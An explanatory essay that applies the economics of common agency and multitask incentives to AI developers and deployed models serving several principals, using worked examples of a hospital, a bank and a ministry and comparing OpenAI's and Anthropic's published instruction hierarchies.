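# Common agency and AI systems that serve many principals

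## What common agency is and how an AI model fits it

In economics, common agency is a situation in which several parties try to influence one agent at the same time, each with its own rewards and penalties. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) set out a general model of it. Earlier work had mostly treated specific cases, such as sharecropping or commodity taxes.

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a ministry all buy access to the same AI model. The hospital has it draft discharge letters and counts how many its doctors sign without corrections. The bank has it answer customers and counts the enquiries that close without staff stepping in. The ministry uses it for replies to benefit claimants and counts how many go out before the legal deadline. Each renews, expands or cancels its contract according to its own count, and the company that makes the model has one development budget to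 divide among the three.

The hospital, the bank and the ministry are the principals, the parties that reward or penalise an agent to influence what it does. The company is the agent, the party whose choice affects them. Each count is a performance measure, the observable result on which a principal bases its reward. None of the three customers can watch the company at work, so they do not know whether its engineers spent a month looking for rare errors in drug doses or skipped the job. Economists call a choice that the principals cannot observe a hidden action. The customers can only infer it from results, which also depend on luck, such as a run of patients with simple cases.

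A claimant who receives a quick but mistaken reply is an outsider, because the agent's choice affects her but she offers the agent no reward or penalty. If she complains and the ministry then cuts its payment, her interest affects the company, but only to the extent that the ministry chooses to act on it.

Economists judge the outcome in such a case against two benchmarks. The first best is the best outcome available if the principals could observe the agent's effort. The second best is the best outcome that cooperating principals can reach when they can't observe it. To illustrate the gap with invented figures, suppose the company dislikes uncertain income, so that it values an income of w million dollars at √w, and could take other business that it values at 4. It will then serve the three customers with ordinary care for a flat $16 million. Extra checking for errors lowers that value by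 1. If the customers can see the checking, they can pay for it directly. The company needs √w − 1 = 4, so they pay it $25 million, which is $9 million more than for ordinary care.

If the customers cannot see whether the company checks, they have to pay by results. Suppose a good year has probability 0.8 if the company checks and 0.3 if it does not. Checking raises the chance of good-year pay by 0.5, so √w must be 2 higher after a good year than after a bad one to cover the effort. √w must also average 5, or the company will refuse the contract. The customers therefore pay $29.16 million after a good year and $11.56 million after a bad one, an average of $25.64 million. The extra $0.64 million only compensates the company for bearing risk. If checking is worth $11 million to the three customers together, they gain $2 million from it in the first best and $1.36 million in the second best.

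Both figures apply when the customers agree on a joint contract. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, each customer sets its payment separately, and the outcome is generally worse than even the second best when hidden effort is costly to reward.

### Delegated and intrinsic common agency

Principals can come to share an agent in two ways. In delegated common agency, several parties choose, perhaps without consulting one another, to give the same agent the right to make certain decisions. Bernheim and Whinston's main example is wholesale trade, where brokers and commission merchants sell for many manufacturers. In the United States in 1972, such intermediaries handled over $85 billion of $695 billion in wholesale trade, about an eighth. Many manufacturers' agents refused to carry two directly competing products, but the manufacturers' interests still conflicted because each wanted more of the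 agent's selling time.

In intrinsic common agency, the agent already has the right to make a decision that affects others, and they try to influence that decision. Nobody hires the agent into this position. Examples are a firm that owes tax to both a state and a federal government, and a brand manager who answers to a marketing director and a finance director with different aims.

The three customers in the opening case chose to delegate work to the company. A data protection authority that can fine the company delegated nothing, but the company's choices affect matters within its mandate, whoever buys the model. In practice, the hospital can take its letters to another supplier, while the authority must remain concerned with what the company does. This distinction is less clear when only a few developers serve the market, because a bank with two or three possible suppliers delegates less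 freely.

The principals act separately in both kinds of common agency. Bernheim and Whinston treat the shareholders of a public company as a single principal even when they disagree, because voting procedures guarantee one collective decision about managers' pay. Government agencies seldom coordinate like this, and competition law may forbid firms in the same industry to do so.

### Who sees which results

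In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the agent's action is hidden, but every principal observes the full outcome, including the parts that matter only to other principals. Bernheim and Whinston note that a principal may therefore learn more than it could from its own payoff alone.

The agent cares only about the total it will receive for each outcome, so a principal who sees everything can cancel what another has offered. If the hospital promises the company $5 million for a good year of discharge letters, the bank can cancel that bonus by lowering its own payment by $5 million in exactly those years. Bernheim and Whinston base their proofs on this step, in which each principal first undoes the others' offers and then, in effect, proposes a total contract of its own.

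A bank that sees only its own enquiries cannot tie a payment to the hospital's letters, because it never reads them. It can only raise its own bonus, which may perhaps draw engineers away from the letters. The three customers in the example are in the same position as long as each keeps its records private. Test scores that anyone can look up put them closer to the case where each customer sees the work done for the others. Bernheim and Whinston's results should therefore be applied with some caution to an AI company's customers who keep their records private.

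### The developer as agent

One way to fit the theory to AI, as in the opening case, is to treat the developer, the company that builds the model, as the agent. Its action is all the choices that shape the model, including which data to train on, how long to test, and how readily the model should refuse a request or admit doubt. Customers reward the developer with subscriptions, advertisers with fees, and investors with capital, while regulators threaten it with fines. By Bernheim and Whinston's reasoning, shareholders who vote together count as one principal, and a lender or large corporate backer with a separate contract counts as another.

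Common agency can apply even though the developer is an organisation with its own factions. Bernheim and Whinston leave open how the agent reaches its choice, and allow that it may result from "some complex organizational interaction" that no theory of a single maximising mind would describe. Many of their results require only that a given total reward leads to a given action.

Two other assumptions fit worse. In the model, the principals write the reward schemes and the agent accepts or declines them. An AI developer usually posts a price list instead, and a small customer accepts or declines it, so that customer's reward scheme is little more than the decision to renew. Bernheim and Whinston also assume that any principal can drive the agent out of the arrangement by threatening a large enough penalty. A government might be able to do that, but the hospital can only cancel its own contract,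 and the company will go on serving the bank.

### The running model as agent

The agent in the theory can also be the running model. The developer that trained it, the business customer that builds a product on it, and the user who types a request all try to influence it with instructions. Developers have published documents on whose instructions should prevail.

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. (OpenAI's word for the business customer is "developer", which invites confusion with the company that makes the model.)

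| Level | Who writes the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec, its policies or messages to the model | OpenAI |
| Developer | The business customer, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; the business customer can replace the defaults |
| User | The user, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and the business customer; the user can replace the defaults |
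| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults | The business customer or the user, even by implication |

Text that the model finds on a web page or in a quoted document has no authority unless a higher-level party grants it. The model should gather every instruction that might apply, then discard those that conflict with higher-level instructions and those that a later message at the same level has replaced. No request can lift a root rule, and if two root principles conflict, the model should do nothing. Users can implicitly lift some guidelines, such as the one against swearing when they ask the model to talk like a pirate.

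OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, but kept the order of the parties. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, business customers direct their applications within them, and users steer the model within the limits set by both. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", though OpenAI had moved one principle, on controlling side effects, down from root to user level.

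Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company treats as the final authority on its intentions for its model Claude, contains a looser ranking. Under the January 2026 text, Claude should trust Anthropic, "operators" (the business customers) and users, roughly in that order. Anthropic calls all three principals, meaning those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, whether or not they pay. The order is not strict. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them, and Claude should always tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. More broadly, thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

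These rankings settle conflicts by priority, while the economic models settle them by payment. Suppose the bank instructs the model to discuss only the bank's own products, and a customer asks for a comparison with a rival's mortgage. Under OpenAI's ranking, the bank's instruction stands because it breaks no higher rule, even if the comparison would save the customer $3,000 and cost the bank only $1,000 in profit. In a common agency model, both would make the agent an offer, and the customer could outbid the bank. Priority prevents a rich user from paying to get around the safety rules, but it also lets a mild preference of the bank override a pressing need of the customer, unless whoever wrote the rules foresaw the case.

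Payment still matters indirectly. OpenAI justifies the broad latitude it gives business customers by trusting that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". A customer who finds a bank's AI model too restrictive is supposed to change banks. This financial reward or penalty reaches the bank well before it reaches the developer, if it reaches the developer at all.

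This second version also has hidden action, and some parties can see more of what the model does than others. OpenAI may insert system messages that the business customer does not know about, and it may withhold the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The user typically sees even less, only the messages meant for the user's screen. Outsiders have no level in the ranking, so anyone the model's answer harms depends for protection on the rules that OpenAI wrote at the top level, such as those against helping with violence.

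### Training in place of wages

The analogy is weakest where the model is supposed to respond to a reward. A wage changes what a worker has reason to do without changing her tastes, whereas training changes the model itself, before the hospital or the bank has sent it any requests. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training, with content that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Once the model is running, the hospital has nothing to offer it, since the fee goes to the developer and the model cannot leave for a better-paying customer.

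Training an AI model involves rewards in a technical sense, meaning scores that make some behaviour more likely in future. If several parties each set part of that score, the model would resemble a common agent quite closely. Usually the developer alone sets the score, and the other parties influence it through what they pay the developer.

An economist who finds an agent shirking looks for a flaw in the reward scheme. But a trained model may depart from its instructions even without an incentive to do so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. In OpenAI's own tests, which used scenarios written to cover the whole Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover tone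 and accuracy as well as the order of command. A better offer from the hospital could reduce the remaining failures only by giving the developer a reason to work on them, so the economic theory applies most directly to the developer.

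## Theory: why several principals buy too little hidden effort

In Bernheim and Whinston's model, J principals face one agent, whose hidden action determines how likely each outcome is. The principals are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain. They make their offers at the same time, each listing a payment for every outcome. The offers are in equilibrium if no principal could gain by changing only its own offer.

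Since each principal can cancel the others' payments, it can in effect set the agent's total pay to whatever it likes. An equilibrium total is therefore one that no principal wants to change. Lemma 1 turns this into a test. Write q for the principals' joint benefit, y₀ for the agent's total pay in equilibrium and y for any other total. The equilibrium must then maximise the average value of

(q − y) + (J − 1)(y₀ − y).

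If the principals cooperated, they would maximise only the first term. The second term adds any saving on the agent's pay another J − 1 times, because each principal hopes to keep the whole saving for itself. Any total that passes the test can arise in equilibrium under some division of the agent's pay among the principals, provided the principals together do at least as well as they would without the agent.

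In equilibrium, the principals' combined offers induce the agent's action at the lowest possible cost (Theorem 1), because a principal that saw a cheaper way to get the same action would use it and keep the difference. Any loss from having separate principals therefore comes from inducing the wrong action, not from overpaying for it.

### Three customers who pay separately

In the opening example, a joint contract would include checking for errors. Checking is worth $11 million to the hospital, the bank and the ministry together, and the bonuses that induce it raise the AI company's average pay by $9.64 million, from a flat $16 million to an average of $25.64 million.

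Suppose instead that the three make separate offers that split the bonuses and the benefit equally, and that all of them see whether the year was good. Each then gains $3.67 million from the checking and pays $8.55 million. If the hospital now changes its offer so that the company's total pay is a flat $16 million, the company stops checking. The hospital loses its $3.67 million of benefit, but its average payment falls by $3.77 million. This is because the other two still pay bonuses when a year turns out well by luck, and the hospital reduces its own payment by the same amount. The hospital gains $0.11 million overall, while the bank and the ministry each lose $0.73 million.

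Dividing the bill differently would not make the arrangement work. By Lemma 1, three separate customers can sustain checking only if it is worth at least $11.32 million to them together, compared with $9.64 million for customers who cooperate. Each further customer raises the threshold by $0.84 million. If the company did no checking, its average pay under the bonus scheme would exceed $16 million by this same amount, and any single customer can take that excess for itself by replacing the bonuses with flat pay.

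Checking may not happen even if its value passes the threshold. If all three customers start from flat pay, one that wants checking has to fund the extra $9.64 million alone but receives only a third of the benefit. No customer will do this unless checking is worth more than $28.92 million in total. If it is worth between $11.32 million and $28.92 million, the customers may settle on either checking or flat pay.

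### When separate principals do as well as cooperating ones

Theorem 2 gives three conditions under which the cooperative outcome survives. The agent may be risk-neutral. It may have no preference among its actions, so principals need not pay it to choose one over another. Or it may already prefer the action they jointly want, so flat pay is enough. Under each condition, there is an equilibrium that no group of principals could improve on by changing their offers together. Principals in pure conflict, where one's gain is always another's loss, therefore also reach the cooperative outcome. As a group they gain nothing from one action over another, so their best joint contract is flat pay for whatever the agent finds easiest.

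Theorem 3 is close to a converse. If the agent is risk-averse, the best joint contract would vary the agent's pay with results, and the agent's behaviour responds smoothly to small changes in pay, then no equilibrium among separate principals yields the cooperative outcome. So separate offers cause a further loss just where hidden action already leaves cooperating principals worse off. The company in the example does not meet the smoothness condition because it can only check or not check, which is why checking can survive when it is worth enough.

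Theorem 4 shows that when the agent chooses how much effort to make, separate principals get too little of it if more effort requires steeper rewards, and so more risk for the agent. Each principal weighs 1/J of the gain from slightly more effort against the full extra cost of inducing it. This is free-riding, which means paying less for something because you expect others who benefit to pay. Bernheim and Whinston could prove only in special cases that an equilibrium exists, though they found no counterexample. They also proposed two institutions that could remove the loss.

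### A formula for one task

A simpler model shows how fast incentives weaken as principals are added. The agent makes an effort e at a cost of ce²/2, and everyone sees a result equal to e plus random noise with variance s. Each unit of effort is worth b to the principals together. Each principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of the result. These rates add up to a, the power of incentives, which is how much the agent's total reward changes per unit change in the measured result. The agent chooses e = a/c. It also dislikes the risk in its pay, which is equivalent to a cost of ra²s/2, where r is its degree of risk aversion.

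Cooperating principals choose a to maximise be − ce²/2 − ra²s/2. Putting a/c in place of e and setting the derivative to zero gives a = b/(1 + rcs).

A separate principal i, whose own benefit is bᵢ per unit, takes the others' combined rate A as given. It can recover through its fixed payment whatever the others pay the agent, so it maximises (bᵢ + A)e − ce²/2 − ra²s/2. The solution is aᵢ = bᵢ − rcs·a. Each principal thus sets its rate below its own benefit by the whole of the term rcs·a, which reflects the cost of risk. Adding up the n rates gives

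a = b/(1 + nrcs).

With b = 1 and rcs = 1, and principals of equal size, the results are as follows.

| Principals | Combined rate | Rate each one pays | Joint surplus, as a share of the first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 44% |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/90 | 18% |

The table divides a fixed benefit among more and more principals, but an AI developer's new customers usually bring benefits of their own. If each customer gains 1 from a unit of effort, the combined rate they pay rises from 1/2 with one customer to 2/3 with two and 9/10 with nine. Nine cooperating customers would pay a combined rate of 4.5. A developer with many customers may therefore work harder than it would for one, yet make only a fifth of the effort they would jointly pay for.

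### If the agent does not mind risk

If the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0), the formula gives a = b for any number of principals, and the free-riding disappears. This is a serious objection to applying the theory to AI companies. Economists usually explain risk aversion by a person's dependence on one income, but a large developer whose shareholders hold many other investments might be close to risk-neutral. In that case, the prediction holds only if something else makes hidden effort costly to reward.

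One possible reason is limited liability, a rule or contract term that caps what a party can lose. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) studies interest groups that pay a risk-neutral policy-maker to work for or against a reform. If payments can take any value, each group's offers for success and failure differ by exactly its own stake, and the policy-maker makes the efficient effort. But he must then compensate groups that the result hurts, and Lefebvre and Martimort expect him to break such a promise. A developer faces the same problem. If a bad year costs the hospital $50 million and a good year earns the developer a $5 million fee, efficient incentives require the developer to pay $45 million after a bad year, which a contract that limits its loss to the fee rules out.

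Free-riding returns when payments cannot fall below zero. Suppose a project succeeds with probability e, effort again costs ce²/2, and the principals pay only for success. A principal that adds a dollar to its promise makes success more likely, but it also pays the extra dollar on successes that would have come anyway. In Lefebvre and Martimort's model with this cost curve, each principal offers its own gain from success minus the total that all of them promise. If n principals together gain S, their promises total S/(1 + n). With S = 1, the total is one half, one third and one tenth for one, two and nine principals. These are the same figures as in the table, even though this model has no risk aversion.

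A principal promises nothing if success is worth less to it than the total promised by all the principals. If success is worth $5 million to the hospital, $4 million to the bank and $1 million to the ministry, the hospital promises $2 million, the bank $1 million and the ministry nothing. A joint contract would promise $5 million, compared with the $3 million they promise separately.

### Contracts for the worst case

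Both calculations assume that the principals know how effort responds to pay. Customers of an AI company may have little idea of what its engineers could do, or neglect to do. In *Robust Contracts in Common Agency*, Marku, Ocampo and Tondji (2022) modelled principals who know only some of the agent's possible actions and judge each contract by the lowest payoff it could give them. With a risk-neutral agent, a contract under which the principal's payoff rises linearly with the agent's is optimal for each principal, because no unknown action can then enrich the agent at that principal's expense. When all principals offer such contracts, each principal and the agent receive a fixed share of total output.

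Efficiency depends on the agent's share of the output, because the agent bears the cost of effort. Suppose the known action costs 1 and yields 4 on average. By Marku and colleagues' formulas, colluding principals leave the agent half of the output, while two equal principals who act separately leave it 42%. The parties' worst-case surplus falls from 2 to 1.63. When the principals act separately, each considers that taking a larger share weakens the agent's effort, but ignores the resulting loss to the other principal.

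This result depends on the form of limited liability. It holds if the agent's total pay cannot be negative, because one principal can then still take from the agent what another pays. If no single principal's payment can be negative, Marku and colleagues find the reverse: separate principals achieve at least as much surplus as colluding ones. A principal that wants a share of the other's output must then pay the agent a fixed fee, which grows with the share. Without limited liability, the outcome is efficient because each principal sells its whole project to the agent for a fixed price. Marku (2019) points out in *Robustness and Games with Linear Best Replies*, an earlier version of this work, that an agent with limited liability cannot make such a purchase.

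A customer of an AI developer who can withhold its fee, but cannot extract money beyond it, fits the case where no single payment may be negative. For this case, Lefebvre and Martimort predict free-riding, while Marku and colleagues predict more surplus than under a joint contract. They disagree even about public goods. In Marku and colleagues' model, principals judge contracts by their worst case and always get the public good if the known cost justifies it. The free-riding prediction looks like the better guide for now, because customers who renew according to their own counts are not buying shares in one another's results. Marku and colleagues' prediction of more surplus also requires a known action whose net value exceeds the most that the other principal's project could produce. Still, limited liability alone does not establish that a shared developer will make too little effort.

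### Audits that everyone leaves to others

A risk-neutral agent may also know better than its principals how hard a job is. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, modelled two legislative committees that oversee one agency and both want its project done. They see what the project cost, but only the agency knows how much of the cost was unavoidable. An agency with an easy job can therefore claim it is hard and put in less effort. To discourage this, the committees ask for less effort whenever the agency reports a hard job. Each committee makes this adjustment separately, so effort falls further than it would under one.

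An audit that reveals how hard the job was removes the whole distortion, so effort reaches the first best even though the committees still make separate offers. But each committee decides alone whether to pay for an audit, and both learn the findings. Suppose two customers of an AI company are in this position, and knowing the truth is worth $10 million to each. If an audit that is certain to succeed costs between $10 million and $20 million, neither buys it, although together they would gain. Likewise, nine such customers could fail to commission an audit that costs up to $90 million. The customers agree with each other, but each counts only its own benefit. If the audit costs less than $10 million, only one customer needs to buy it, but each may still wait for the other to do so.

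Better audits widen the range of costs at which Gailmard's principals audit too little, and can leave them worse off. Suppose two customers can each buy an audit that costs $2 million and succeeds 70% of the time. A second audit raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 91%, which is worth $2.1 million to the customer that buys it, so both customers audit. If the success rate improves to 75%, the second audit is worth only $1.875 million to its buyer, so only one customer audits. The customers' joint gain after costs falls from $14.2 million to $13 million. This loss occurs only near the success rate at which the second audit stops being worth its cost, and further improvement makes up for it.

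Making oversight a larger part of a principal's job also widens the gap, because the benefit to others grows along with its own. But a benefit that only the auditing principal enjoys, such as publicity for exposing waste, makes it more willing to audit. Gailmard offers only suggestive evidence, citing Joel Aberbach's 1990 finding that specialised oversight committees in the US Congress had less developed information networks than other committees.

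Gailmard assumes that all the principals learn of every finding. If a bank keeps its audit of a model confidential, the hospital cannot free-ride on it and has to repeat the work or go without. His result fits best where customers use the same base model (the general model before any customisation) and one published test would inform them all.

The conclusion changes if audits complement each other. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) considers two regulators of a firm that can either work to cut its costs or inflate them and keep the difference. Each regulator's monitoring makes the other's more useful, and both can reward the firm for low costs. Regulators who do not coordinate fully monitor more than coordinated ones, because closer monitoring also makes it cheaper for each to get the firm to cut costs. But they set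 laxer cost targets, and the firm puts less effort into cutting costs despite the additional monitoring. A hospital that tests an AI model for errors in drug doses and a bank that tests it for fraud might likewise make each other's tests more useful.

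## Theory: many tasks, many measures, and the attribute nobody pays for

The models so far treat effort as a single quantity, but an AI company also has to choose where its effort goes. Engineers who spend a month making discharge letters read smoothly cannot spend that month looking for rare errors in drug doses.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay an agent who has several tasks, some harder to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and clear writing. In the model, a single bonus has both effects because it raises the reward for teaching basic skills, so a teacher gives up more pay for each hour spent on anything else.

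### One principal and a task it cannot measure

Suppose the hospital is the only customer. The company can put effort e₁ into fluent letters, which the hospital measures with some noise, and e₂ into finding dose errors, which the hospital cannot measure. Its cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂. The last term makes the tasks compete, since more effort on either one raises the cost of further effort on the other. Let a unit of effort be worth b₁ to the hospital on the first task and b₂ on the second, and let risk aversion and the variance of the noise both equal 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives the best rate of pay for fluent letters as

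a₁ = (b₁ − ½b₂)/1.75.

If b₁ = 1, the hospital pays a bonus of 0.57 per unit when it does not care about dose errors, 0.29 when it cares about them as much as about fluency, and nothing when it cares about them twice as much. In the last case, it would pay no bonus even if it could count fluent letters perfectly, because it can encourage the search for errors only by making work on fluency less attractive.

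The formula assumes that the company would do some of each task without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend this assumption for people, who often take some pleasure in their work and need extra pay only to go beyond a certain point. They use it to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder with such a bonus would stop attending to detail and giving helpful advice, neither of which the homeowner can measure. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best linear contract is a fixed fee, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

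Fast-food chains fit this account. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees benefit from the restaurant's long-term value, so they have reason to look after it even when they are strongly rewarded for sales. A salaried manager with the same rewards might let the restaurant deteriorate. Ambitious managers may simply prefer to become franchisees, however, so the pattern doesn't prove the theory.

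A measure can also reward the wrong mix of tasks. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of lecture notes on the economics of uncertainty, gives a formula for this case. Suppose the hospital wants only safe letters but can pay only for signed ones. A unit of dose-checking adds 1 to safety and 0.5 to the count of signed letters, while a unit of polishing adds 1 to the count and nothing to safety. If the two tasks do not compete and the company does not mind risk, the best bonus per signed letter is 0.4 of the value of a unit of safety. The company then polishes twice as much as it checks, and the hospital gets a fifth of the first-best surplus. This loss is especially relevant to large AI developers because it occurs even when they are not risk-averse.

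Holmstrom and Milgrom advise employers to give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to a second worker, with weak incentives. An AI developer can do this internally by paying its safety team fixed salaries, but its customers' payments still affect the team's size.

Dividing the work is easier with a running model. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models a designer who gives copies of one model different reward functions and combines their outputs. In some cases, the combination produces a result that no single reward function could get from one copy. For example, each copy might list references on one topic, and the designer might then merge the lists into a balance of topics that no single prompt could produce. But one designer controls all the rewards, so the paper's model has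 no conflict between principals.

### Two principals with different tasks

Avinash Dixit extended the multitask model to several principals in 1996. According to *Incentives in Common Agency* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2001), each principal in his model rewards the task that matters to it and insures the agent against doing badly on the others, sometimes even paying the agent to do badly. Dixit saw this as a reason for the relatively flat wages of public employees. He wrote about the subject again in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997) and in *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (2002), which compares the theory with case studies.

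This derivation extends the one-task formula from the previous section to several tasks. Let the vector e be the agent's effort on each task, b the value of that effort to all the principals together, and a the total rate of pay for each task. The matrix C describes how effort on each task affects the cost of effort on every task, and the matrix S contains the variances and covariances of the noise. The agent raises each effort until its marginal cost equals its rate of pay, so Ce = a and e = C⁻¹a.

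Cooperating principals maximise the value of the effort minus its cost and the cost of risk,

b·e − ½e·Ce − ½r a·Sa.

Putting C⁻¹a in place of e and setting the derivative to zero gives C⁻¹(b − a) = rSa. Multiplying by C and rearranging gives

(I + rCS)a = b,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged.

As with one task, a separate principal i that sees every result solves the same problem with bᵢ + A in place of b, where A stands for the others' combined rates. Its best rates are aᵢ = bᵢ − rCSa, and adding these up over n principals gives

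(I + nrCS)a = b.

Two tasks have the same costs as in the hospital example, and each is worth 1 per unit. The hospital wants the first and a bank wants the second. Risk aversion and both noise variances equal 1, and the noise on the two tasks is unrelated. If the hospital and the bank cooperate, they pay the company a total of 0.40 per unit of each result. If they act separately and each sees both results, each pays 0.625 per unit on its own task and charges the company 0.375 per unit on the other's, so the total falls to 0.25.

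The hospital charges for the bank's good results because doing so saves it money. The charge reduces the company's workload and its exposure to luck, so the company will accept a lower fixed fee. The bank gets worse service as a result.

Sinclair-Desgagné describes the total incentive under Dixit's model as the cooperative incentive divided by the number of principals. This slightly overstates the reduction, because only the risk term grows with the number of principals. In the example, dividing by two would give 0.20.

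### When each principal pays only for its own task

The lecture notes suggest removing the charges by preventing each principal from observing the others' results, or by forbidding it to base payments on them. In the notes' version, where the tasks do not compete, the rates then return to the cooperative level.

But when tasks compete, this remedy makes incentives too strong. In the example, a hospital and a bank that each pay only for their own task set a rate of 0.57, well above the cooperative 0.40. The hospital sets the rate that a lone customer would set if the second task had no value, because it ignores the bank's loss when its bonus pulls engineers away from the bank's work. The bank does the same. Their competition for the company's attention exposes the company to risk, for which they must compensate it.

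| Arrangement | Rate on each task | Joint surplus, as a share of the first best |
|---|---|---|
| The principals cooperate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Each acts alone and sees both results | 0.25 | 34% |
| Each acts alone and pays only for its own task | 0.57 | 33% |

The gap widens with more customers. If the ministry joins with a third task of the same kind, the rate becomes 0.33 under cooperation, 0.14 when each customer sees everything, and 0.60 when each pays only for its own task. The surplus falls to 33%, 22% and 12% of the first best, respectively. So separate principals can make incentives either too weak or too strong, and the number of principals alone does not determine which.

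For customers of an AI company, the contest for attention seems the more likely outcome, because they mostly keep their records private. Even if they published everything, the hospital would need a contract under which its fee falls whenever the bank's customers get good service. If no customer can set a negative rate, each chooses zero for the other's task, and the total returns to 0.57. This limit does not apply to a regulator that can fine the company for how it serves other parties.

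Carrasco (2010), in *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, found that competition for an agent's attention strengthens incentives in a different model. A firm carries out two public projects and knows better than its regulators how cheaply it could complete them. A single regulator tolerates high costs on both, because stricter targets would let an efficient firm earn more from its private knowledge. With one regulator per project, tolerating high costs does less to limit those earnings, because a firm that relaxes on one project works harder on the other. Both regulators therefore demand lower costs. The firm also keeps more of the gain from being efficient, so it invests more in its ability beforehand. The stronger incentives are an improvement here because they were too weak under a single regulator.

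### A task with no payment

So far, every task has had a principal who pays for it. An unrewarded attribute is a quality that people care about but no principal's payment depends on. For the ministry's claimants, it might be whether a reply that meets the deadline is also correct.

Suppose the company cares a little about such a quality for its own reasons, such as its engineers' professional pride, and would put 0.5 units of effort into it if nobody paid for anything else. This effort competes with the two paid tasks just as they compete with each other. The rates on the paid tasks are now higher, because the company can take effort from the unpaid task and so responds more strongly to pay.

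| Arrangement | Rate on each paid task | Effort on each paid task | Effort on the unpaid attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principals cooperate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each acts alone and sees both results | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Each acts alone and pays only for its own task | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The arrangement that gives paying customers the least effort leaves the most for everyone else. The company has less reason to abandon what it would have done anyway when the principals' bonuses cancel one another out. If the principals compete for its attention instead, the attribute nobody pays for loses 70% of the effort it would otherwise receive.

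This protection depends on the company's dislike of risk. If the company is risk-neutral and nothing limits what it can lose, the rate on each paid task rises to its full value of 1 in all three arrangements, and effort on the unpaid attribute drops to zero. A risk-neutral developer may therefore spare its customers from free-riding, but an outsider who cares about the unpaid attribute is worse off.

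All these effects reverse if work on one task also helps with the others. Cleaning the training data for the hospital might also remove errors that would have misled claimants, and a larger bonus from the hospital would then benefit them too. Whether a quality competes with the paid tasks or benefits from them is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between, say, accuracy and willingness to admit doubt.

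Principals who value an unmeasured attribute can protect it by holding back their other bonuses, as the hospital did above. But when they act separately, each has too little reason to do so. Suppose accuracy for claimants is worth 0.25 per unit to each of the two customers. If they cooperate, they cut the rate on the paid tasks from 0.50 to 0.375, and effort on accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.375. If each pays only for its own task, the rate falls only from 0.60 to 0.55, and effort on accuracy rises from 0.15 to 0.20. A customer that cuts its own bonus bears the whole loss on its own task but shares the gain in accuracy, so restraint is subject to free-riding, just as effort is.

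### Three reasons why nobody pays

An attribute may go unrewarded because nobody can measure it. For example, a user who asks a model for advice over several years may become better or worse at judging things for herself, and no one has a reliable measure of that change. Principals who care about such an attribute can still give it some protection by weakening their other incentives, as in the hospital example.

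Other attributes are measurable, but no principal has a stake in them. The ministry could have officials re-examine a sample of replies each month and count the wrong ones. Instead it pays for meeting the deadline, perhaps because a late reply embarrasses the minister and a wrong one mostly hurts the claimant. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for weak incentives does not apply here. Because the ministry does not value accuracy, it has no reason to protect it by reducing the bonus for speed, and a more accurate test of the replies would not change that.

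In the remaining case, people value the attribute and could measure it, but they are too scattered to pay for it. Suppose an accuracy check costs $1 million and would save each of 10,000 claimants $300. Together they would gain $3 million, but no claimant will spend $1 million to save $300, and collecting $100 from each would be expensive. A single bank with $3 million at stake would buy the check. Organised interests can therefore direct the agent's attention towards their concerns even when unorganised people would lose more.

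The reasons can overlap, and one can hide another. If nobody has tried to measure the errors in benefit replies, an observer cannot easily tell whether the errors are hard to measure or whether nobody who could fund the work wanted the answer.

### An incomplete objective with a single principal

AI researchers have studied a related problem with one principal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares writing a reward function to drafting a contract, since both inevitably leave out part of what the writer wants. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed the harm this omission can cause. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can give an AI system an objective that mentions only some of them. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another.

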